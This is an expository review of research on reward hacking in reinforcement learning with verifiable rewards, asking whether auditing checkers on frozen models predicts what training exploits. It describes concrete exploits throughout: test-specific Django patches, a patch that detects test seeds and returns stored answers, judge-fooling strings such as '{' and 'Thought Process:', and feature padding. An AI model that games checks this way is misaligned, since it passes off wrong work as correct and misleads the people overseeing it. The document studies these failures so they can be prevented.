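# Whether frozen-model evaluation reveals reward hacking under training pressure

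## What a frozen-model test measures and what training adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model writes many answers, an automatic checker scores each one, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Checkers sometimes pass wrong answers, and training then rewards those errors. If the model's score rises while its real performance falls, researchers call this reward hacking. Finding faults in a checker takes little compute and no training, because researchers can test it on outputs from models whose weights stay fixed, or "frozen". Researchers disagree about how much these tests reveal about what a model would learn during training.

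### A wrong program that passes its tests

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 programming problems. Problem 58 is to return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the common elements but then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep order. The elements still came out in order on the benchmark's own inputs, so the program passed. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) exposed the fault in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by generating many more inputs for each problem. When both lists were [6, 8, 1], the program did not return [1, 6, 8].

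That program looks like an honest mistake, but other cases are more blatant. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests for real bugs in open-source software without fixing the bugs. One patch to the web framework Django set the required security variables only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

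Suppose a developer now trains a model on problems like these. The model being trained is called the policy, and for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. The test suite is the verifier, which gives each output a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A verifier can also be a rule that compares a final number with an answer key, or a second language model, called a judge. The training reward is the average reward the verifier gives the policy's outputs, and training increases it. The true reward is the average that an error-free check of the intended task would give those outputs.

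Almost no task has an error-free check, so experimenters estimate the true reward with a gold check, a more trustworthy test that they keep out of training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on tasks with about three tests each and used a separate set of about 105 tests per task as the gold check. Gold checks can also be wrong. For one of Zhang's tasks, 48 of the 102 extra tests had the wrong expected output because the stored answers came from a buggy reference solution.

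The training log cannot replace the gold check. It contains prompts, outputs and verifier scores, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that it would look the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were wrong. Correctness affects training only through the verifier's score.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

A program that passes when it should fail can serve as evidence for four claims, each stronger than the one before:

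1. The verifier accepts some wrong output.
2. A given frozen policy produces such outputs at a measurable rate.
3. Training raises that rate.
4. True reward falls as a result.

A verifier is exploitable if it accepts even one output confirmed to be wrong, no matter who wrote the output or how hard they had to look for it. The hard part is confirming that the output is wrong. When Rajan hid the reference fix from the attacking model and asked it for patches that cheat, 28 of the 91 patches that passed turned out to be the reference fix itself.

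A policy's propensity for a given kind of output is the rate at which it produces that kind. Measuring its propensity for accepted wrong outputs requires sampling answers to ordinary prompts and scoring them with both the verifier and the gold check. The result can be very different from what the verifier's faults suggest. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a judge that accepts a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the mathematics problems they tried. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy gave 174,760 answers, and only 19 of them fell into any of 14 known families of judge-fooling output, a propensity of about one in 9,000.

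An experimenter has to update the model's weights to show directly that training raises the rate of reward hacking. The experimenter saves outputs at intervals during the run, applies the gold check, and compares the results with those from step 0, because an imperfect verifier will accept some wrong answers from the start. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only when its share of accepted wrong outputs was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

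The last claim is causal, and a single run is weak evidence for it because true reward can fall for reasons unrelated to the verifier, such as an unstable learning rate. Zhang's design is stronger because it compares two sets of models trained on the same tasks, with the same random seeds and computing budget, where only the test suite that determined the reward differed.

None of these claims implies the next. The training algorithm connects them, and a single step of it is short enough to describe on one page.

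### One training step by hand

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most of the experiments discussed here. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the output's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

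Take the sorting problem above and a group of eight programs. Two are correct. One has the set bug and passes the tests regardless. Five fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375² = 1.875. Dividing by seven, as is usual for a sample, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.518. Each accepted program therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.518 = 1.21, and each rejected one −0.375 / 0.518 = −0.72. (Some implementations divide by eight, which gives 1.29 and −0.77 and changes nothing in the argument.)

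| Program | Number in group | Advantage with the weak tests | Advantage with an error-free check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.21 | +1.62 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | +1.21 | −0.54 |
| Wrong and rejected | 5 | −0.72 | −0.54 |

The buggy program gets the same advantage as a correct one. The weak tests push its probability up, where an error-free check would have pushed it down, and they also weaken the push toward the two correct programs. The programs consist of different tokens, so they change the weights differently, but the reward does not distinguish the buggy program from the correct ones.

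The buggy program's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If the two correct programs had not been sampled, the buggy one would have had the only reward in the group and an advantage of 2.47, about twice as much. In Zhang's runs, between 11.9% and 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program had no correct program among those that passed, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect code. If all eight programs had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt. If the buggy program had not been sampled, the flaw in the test suite that let it pass would have had no effect on that step, and an audit of the verifier does not measure whether the policy samples such a program.

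### Random and systematic errors

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. It differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the policy is correct.

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. If a verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability 0.2 and rejects any correct one with probability 0.1, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but it still favours correct answers, and no style of wrong answer earns more on average than another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that random errors mostly slow learning, though with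 a fixed training budget they can also lower final accuracy.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the prompt or the output. If the policy can learn to produce that feature, the error rate can change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers that accept any output containing a chosen word. Before training, few wrong answers contain the word, so the measured false positive rate is low. Training rewards each answer that contains it, so the policy uses the word more often and the false positive rate rises, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Weak test suites also err systematically, because they pass the same wrong program on every attempt and the error never averages out. False negatives can also shape behaviour. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with a checker that rejected correct answers in English began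 answering in Chinese. Some systematic errors end in the collapse of the policy's performance, while others have little effect.

### What counts as reward hacking

The standard formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the training reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

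J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the verifier scores π′ higher than π, but π′ is actually worse. One such pair is enough to make the verifier hackable, even if training would never move from π to π′, so the definition is very easy to satisfy. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every possible randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant. Knowing that a verifier is hackable in this sense therefore gives almost no information about a particular training run.

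Moya and colleagues adapted the definition to training runs by counting a policy as reward hacking if it has a higher training reward and a lower true reward than it had at some earlier time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward is below that of a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a policy climbs from 30% correct to 60% and then slides to 50%, while its training reward rises throughout. The slide is reward hacking under the first definition but not under the second if the base policy is the one it started from, because 50% is still above 30%.

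These invented figures illustrate what the definition leaves out. The first row describes a policy, and each later row describes a possible result of training it against a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

| | Correct (true reward) | Wrong but accepted | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Inflated reward without harm | 40% | 30% | 70% |
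| Plateau | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Reward hacking | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Accepted wrong answers became more frequent in all three results, so training exploited the verifier each time. True reward fell only in the last result. A plateau is a tie in true reward, which Skalse and colleagues' definition does not count as reward hacking, though it may still be a loss if training with a better verifier would have brought the same policy to 60%. The training reward alone cannot distinguish the bottom two rows.

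In Zhang's main experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward without measured harm. Models trained on them ended with a training reward 8.37 percentage points above that of models trained on the stronger tests. On tasks outside the training set, they scored 0.20 points lower, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the deficit. The share of rewarded programs that failed the gold check was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which gives no sign that training amplified the errors. The models were small and the runs lasted 400 steps, so results could differ for larger models or harder tasks.

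### Two things that can be frozen

"Frozen-model evaluation" can refer to testing either of two things. One is the policy before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and ran them against both test suites, which showed where the weak spots were before the first weight update. A test like this directly measures the starting model's propensity to reward hack. Any conclusion about training is a forecast that a later training run can confirm or refute.

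A frozen-model test can also measure a finished model. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and the language models that reviewed the patches judged 12 to be wrong. This result cannot show whether training made such patches more common, because it includes no earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from before or during training) for comparison. The benchmark's tests may also have little in common with the verifiers that rewarded those models in training. Two tests can therefore both use fixed weights and a gold check, while one examines what a policy might learn and the other examines what a model does now.

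There are three competing views of what tests with fixed weights can show. The first is that developers should examine the verifier by itself and repair every fault they find before training. This fits Rajan's audits, although Rajan makes no claim about training. The second is that only a training run shows which faults matter, since Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rate does not determine the outcome. Lyu and colleagues defend the third view, that the risk depends on the policy and the verifier together. On this view, measuring how often the policy produces each kind of wrong output and how often the verifier accepts it can predict what training will exploit first.

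## The case for auditing the verifier before training

A developer who repairs a verifier before training does not need to predict what the policy will do. In the sorting example, adding one test that catches the ordering bug changes the faulty program's advantage from +1.21 to −0.54, no matter which policy writes the program or how often. With rewards of 0 and 1, an output that the verifier rejects cannot get a positive advantage, so training cannot reinforce it.

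A single hole in the verifier can be enough to ruin a training run, because a run may sample more than 100,000 outputs and each reward makes the rewarded output more common. Audits are also cheap. Rajan paid $14.36 in model fees for the execution checks on 49 programming tasks. A developer can therefore afford to search widely and repair any holes found before paying for training. The value of auditing first depends on what auditors find in real verifiers and whether those holes would have damaged training.

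### Fuzzing the reward code

Software engineers often test a program by feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this technique to verifiers. Ray wrote three deliberately faulty verifiers, which checked arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and small Python functions, and paired each with a stricter version. The faults were ordinary programming mistakes. For example, the arithmetic verifier accepted an answer if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, and the JSON verifier checked that the required fields existed but didn't check their values. A generator then produced wrong outputs aimed at each fault, and both versions of the verifier scored them.

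Over ten random seeds, the faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, though Ray notes that this result applies only to the generated cases. The faulty verifiers' rates do not estimate how often real verifiers fail, since Ray planted the faults and designed the generator to target them.

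The stepwise repairs are more informative because they show which errors each check removes. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong arithmetic answers from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed all of them. For tool calls, checking the argument values gave the largest single drop, from 374 of 500 to 187.

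Ray then ran three existing open-source checkers. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a fault depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. The JSON checker failed to parse any of its 80 wrong inputs, so it accepted none of them and would have received a perfect score in an audit that reported only the false-positive rate.

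To test whether training on reward would lead to exploitation of the planted faults, Ray trained a simple learner that chooses from a fixed pool of answer templates, with one adjustable weight for each. When the faulty arithmetic verifier supplied the reward, the learner reached a training reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the figures were 0.91 and 91%. The pool already contained the wrong answers that the faulty verifier accepts, so the experiment does not show that a learner could find them on its own. A language model does not choose from such a pool, and Ray states that the results are not an estimate of how often fine-tuning would lead a model to exploit these faults.

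### Wrong patches in code environments

Rajan audited verifiers that developers actually use, the test suites in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of real bugs in open-source Python projects, each with a test suite and a reference fix. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposed up to three cheating patches per task. Claude Sonnet 4 got a patch past the tests on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%. Rajan then compared every passing patch with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. Excluding these tasks lowered the rate to 22.4%. The first version of the audit gave the higher figure, which Gupta and Joshi quote as 28.5% in their survey.

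The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks with an accepted patch that behaves differently from the reference fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The test suites were the same in every row. The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a fix can differ from the reference and still be valid. The last row is closest to the situation of a policy in training, which does not see the reference fix. A policy gets far more attempts than the attacker did, but it has not been asked to cheat.

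Rajan also examined data already used for training. Developers trained the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 recorded attempts at programming tasks, which they kept because the submitted patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. Language models reviewed those patches and classified between 6.4% and 10.5% of the 873 as wrong, depending on the reviewer. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. In a newer public dataset, Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3%.

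These wrong patches came from a released training set, so they are better evidence than anything an attacker wrote on request. They show that weak tests let wrong code into training, but not what the model learned from it, and Rajan writes of the audit, "we make no training claim". Selecting passing attempts once is also a much weaker pressure than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement.

Closing holes in advance is difficult because repairs often fail. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. A model acting as judge classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as now safe, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Later work that checked every repair by running it did much better, producing working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

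Even a careful repair covers only the exploits that somebody has found. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version and repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each one twice, once without seeing the tests and once with access to them. The model found a wrong patch that the verifier accepted on 23 of the 100 tasks.

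### Correct work with an unwanted extra

An agent can also complete its task but change something it wasn't asked to change. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the verifiers in two benchmarks for software agents detect such changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses forms and catalogues in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich, whose company makes automation tools that include checks for such side effects, started from a correct run and made one edit by hand. Abrich then inspected the stored data independently and ran the benchmark's own verifier on the result.

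Both verifiers were good at catching missing and incorrect work. AppWorld rejected all 168 runs with an omission or a wrong value. WorkArena rejected 84 of 93 such runs, and in the other nine the omitted field held the right value by default.

The verifiers did accept some runs that made unrequested changes. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write of the correct run in 48 tasks. In six of them, which came from two task templates, the repeat created extra data and the run still passed. In one template, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers, and the tests accepted a run that sent the same request twice. Adding a single check on the number of requests caught the duplicates and still passed the correct runs. In WorkArena, the verifier accepted all 36 valid runs that filled in a form field outside the task, although 48 further pairs of runs gave no usable result. WorkArena has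 a script that records such changes, but it stores the record in the web page, and submitting the form usually loads a new page before the verifier reads the record.

Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the payment template. Abrich worked out from their reward formulas that the duplicate request would earn the same full reward as the correct run. Because equal rewards give equal advantages, training would neither remove the duplicate from a policy that already sends it nor push any other policy toward sending it. This weakens the claim that one hole in the verifier is enough. Training pushes a policy toward a hole only when the policy can reach it more easily than a correct answer, and a duplicate request requires everything the correct run does plus one more call.

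Abrich trained no policy and chose the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the counts do not estimate how common such loopholes are. Agents do sometimes repeat a payment request on their own. Of the 249 published AppWorld baseline runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same call twice, though all 29 failed the tests.

### Judges that accept almost nothing

The case for auditing first is stronger for language-model judges, because a training run has already collapsed by exploiting a flaw that a simple audit can detect. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw each question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.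 On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the finished policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge scored about 90% of the responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then audited a range of judges with ten near-empty responses: a blank space, punctuation marks, and phrases that normally open a solution, some of them in other languages. They used five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general science. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

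| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. On normal responses, which attempt an answer, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Near-empty responses become common only when something selects for them, so an auditor has to include them on purpose. Some of the usual remedies were also unreliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the error rate for some judges and raised it for others. On grade-school arithmetic, this combination raised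 the average error rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.8% to 87.6%.

To make the hardened judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments, so this training also worked on phrases the judge had not seen. Zhao and colleagues tested the hardened judges only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them.

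Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment, which they attribute to Li, that did take this last step. Li fine-tuned a judge to reject the strings already known to fool it, then used it as the reward in GRPO. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge. This is the most direct support for the claim that fixing a verifier's known flaws beforehand protects training. A new search still found other strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the repair was incomplete.

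Newer judges still accept some strings that contain no answer, but which strings they accept differs from model to model. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening bracket as the answer to 84.7% of the mathematics problems they tried, but accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted the bracket, and accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%. A list of strings that fooled earlier judges is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the judge that will supply the reward.

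### An audit checked against the exact true reward

Ray, Rajan and Abrich did not train a language model against the verifiers they audited, and Zhao and colleagues audited judges only after a run had collapsed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditing a verifier can predict the outcome of training, in a setting where the true reward can be calculated exactly.

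The task is to explain a security decision. A short list of rules determines whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data include passwords. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all. The policy receives one case with its decision and writes two to four sentences saying which features were responsible.

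A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped. The true reward compares the features that the explanation cites with these minimal reasons. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall R is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is their harmonic mean, less small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision word:

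true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

One explanation from late in training cited eight features, three of which mattered. Its precision was 3/8 = 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55.

The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with one defect that developers might introduce. The outcome-only verifier checks the decision word but not the reasons. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision, and the recall-only verifier computes R without P. Both can give full marks to an explanation that cites everything, including the one above. Of the other four, one misreads some of the cited features at random, one lumps similar features together, one uses an outdated rule list, and one uses a language model to read the explanation.

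Before training, the audit scored a set of prepared explanations with each verifier. Some were faithful, some incomplete, some padded with every feature and some plainly wrong. Two numbers summarise the result. The first is selection error, which covers all pairs of explanations whose true rewards differ:

selection error = P(verifier prefers the worse one) + ½ · P(verifier scores them equally)

Selection error is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that cannot tell good from bad. The second measure is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if this average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

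Selection error matters because GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group mean from each score. A verifier that scores every output 0.3 too low has a large gap, but the subtraction cancels it and leaves the advantages unchanged. A verifier that ranks outputs in the wrong order reverses the direction of some updates.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every output, without affecting the reward. Before training, the model's true reward on unfamiliar rule lists was 0.731. Two control runs trained on the exact reward finished at 0.838 and 0.905. The table gives the other results, with two values where the team ran two seeds.

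| Verifier | Selection error | Gap | Share of steps with an update | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | optimistic | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 | hacked |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | optimistic | 50% | 0.692 | hacked |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | optimistic | 9% | 0.714 | starved |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.192 | pessimistic | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 | diluted |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | pessimistic | 83% | 0.865 | harmless |
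| Outdated rules | 0.066 | pessimistic | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 | harmless |
| Lumped features | 0.036 | optimistic | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 | harmless |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the test cases ended at 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its outputs by citing more features, averaging 7.5 by the end, up from 6.0, and 8.6 in the second run. The researchers had predicted padding before the run, although they did not timestamp the prediction. Word count did not rise, so a monitor that tracked only output length would have missed the padding.

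The other outcomes follow from the audit numbers and the training algorithm. The outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps changed nothing. Random misreading weakened the training signal without favouring any one bad habit. The last three verifiers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little harm. However, the second lumped-features run lost slightly more than the researchers had allowed for.

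The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% misreading have almost the same selection error, but the policy exploited only the first. They differ in the sign of the gap. The language-model judge is an even better test of the audit. The researchers expected hacking because the judge's scores at the start of training were well above the true reward. However, the audit showed little ranking error and a slightly pessimistic gap, and the run finished level with the controls.

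Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the final true reward of the control runs minus that of the run in question:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, against a measured 0.158.

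Even this strong result for auditing first depends on some information from training. The share of steps with an update depends on both the policy and the verifier, so an audit of the verifier cannot measure it. The researchers propose measuring it in a short pilot run, but their fit used the share from the full 150 steps. Without it, the formula explains 77% of the variation in damage among optimistic verifiers instead of 94%, and the audit alone would rank the outcome-only verifier as by far the most harmful.

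The fit is also limited as evidence because the team ran the audit behind these selection errors after the first set of training runs, so only later runs could test the formula as a prediction. They repeated the experiment with new training code, a second model and several other variations. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten comparisons, clearly above the statistical noise in seven, and optimistic verifiers again did more harm for the same selection error. But the size of the damage did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For one sufficiency run, the formula predicted 0.311, but the researchers measured 0.084. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, accounted for the difference.

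One of these tests shows a limit of auditing the verifier. With Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency verifier at first did almost no damage (0.017). After longer supervised training had made the model better at the task, the same verifier did more damage (0.087). The difference came from the policy, so an audit of the verifier would have given the same result in both cases.

The method is also hard to apply to other tasks, because measuring selection error requires knowing which of two outputs is better. For most tasks, a developer would have to estimate selection error with a gold check that has errors of its own. The auditors had also already thought of the behaviour that the policy later learned, since their prepared explanations included padded ones.

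### What an audit can prove

A confirmed hole proves that the verifier is exploitable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is sound, because the audit covers only the outputs that the auditor tried. In Rajan's work on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, an AI agent had up to an hour per task to get wrong results past the graders, and it failed on all 61 tasks that it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference results in simple ways, such as rescaling them or replacing values with invalid numbers, and ran them through 40 of the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and the agent had attempted the tasks for four of those five without finding the fault.

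Auditing a random sample of wrong outputs can bound the verifier's false-positive rate. Suppose an auditor draws n wrong outputs at random from one source and the verifier rejects them all. If the true false-positive rate for that source is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If the verifier rejects all 300 outputs in a sample, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, a policy that produces 100,000 wrong outputs from the same source could still collect about 1,000 undeserved rewards. The bound also stops applying once training changes the policy, because its outputs no longer come from that source.

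We can't tell from either result how often a policy will use a hole during training. Rajan's rate more than doubled with a stronger attacker on the same tests, and Lyu and colleagues' policy almost never produced the kinds of answer that fooled their judge. To estimate this frequency, an auditor also needs to know how often the policy produces the kind of wrong output that the verifier accepts. Multiplying that by the false-positive rate gives the policy's exposure. Zhang's audit of weak programming tests came closer to forecasting this than the audits described here because it drew its programs from the policy about to be trained.

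## The case that only a training run shows what gets exploited

An audit can find more faults in a verifier than a policy will ever exploit. People who hold the second view therefore argue that error rates measured before training do not show which faults will be exploited, and that a developer has to train a policy and apply a gold check to its checkpoints to find out. As they would expect, researchers have found some verifiers that look good in an audit but fail in training, and others that look bad but do no harm.

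### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones because the format is unexpected. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover those correct answers by having a small language model recheck everything the rules rejected. They compared an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters to the same model fine-tuned to check answers.

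Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on answers that the rules had rejected. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against each combination of rules and judge. At every saved checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training questions, sampled answers and had GPT-4o grade them as the gold check. With the untuned judge, the training reward stayed close to the gold-check score throughout, and the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% for a policy trained with the rules alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the two scores agreed for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped without a matching rise in the gold-check score, and benchmark accuracy fell until the run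 collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long, meaningless text.

An accuracy test would have picked the wrong judge. A test with deliberately bad answers does better, but not well enough to settle the matter. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of non-answer, paired them with about 471 problems and counted how often each judge accepted them. These are the rates for six of the 13:

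| Kind of non-answer | Untuned judge (not hacked) | Fine-tuned judge (hacked) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening that asserts the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer is correct | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols, such as "{" | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| HTML or Markdown markup | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Instructions addressed to the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% |

The fine-tuned judge did worse in five of the six rows, so the probes correctly identified the weaker judge. But an auditor who saw only the left-hand column would have called the untuned judge exploitable, even though it was the better choice for training. The gibberish row would have misled an auditor most. The untuned judge accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned judge, yet the policy produced gibberish only when trained against the fine-tuned one.

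Probe results matched training results better when the probes found almost nothing to exploit. Two xVerify judges, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the non-answers in these six categories. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they used a judge of this type as the reward.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports a sharper mismatch between probe results and training outcomes. The probes fooled one judge on fewer than 4% of problems, but all five training runs against it collapsed because the judge approved unfinished solutions that contained no answer. The probes fooled another judge on nearly every problem in a standard mathematics set, but training against it did not collapse because the policy never found the outputs that fooled the judge.

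Judges like these have many faults at once, so it is hard to say which difference between them caused the outcome. Huang and colleagues also show only one run per judge. A cleaner test needs a verifier with a single known fault.

### One planted fault at a time

Egashira and colleagues started from an exact checker and added one fault per run. The task was to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, so a program could compute the true reward for every output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

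| What the verifier did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training Qwen3-1.7B with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers lowered its score by about three points. Another verifier, which accepted "python", had a low false-positive rate at the start of training, but the model trained with it lost the ability to do the task.

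The outputs show why the two words had such different effects. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" started writing Python code, which it couldn't run, and then made up the program's output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. The reward was for a single word, but training reinforces whole outputs, so the policy also learned the kind of answer in which the word usually appears.

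Another of their experiments bears on the advice to repair faults before training. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the right value and changed it to accept them only above that value or only below it. Training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, even though the change looks like a partial repair, since the new verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers. A one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas the original range still centres on the right answer.

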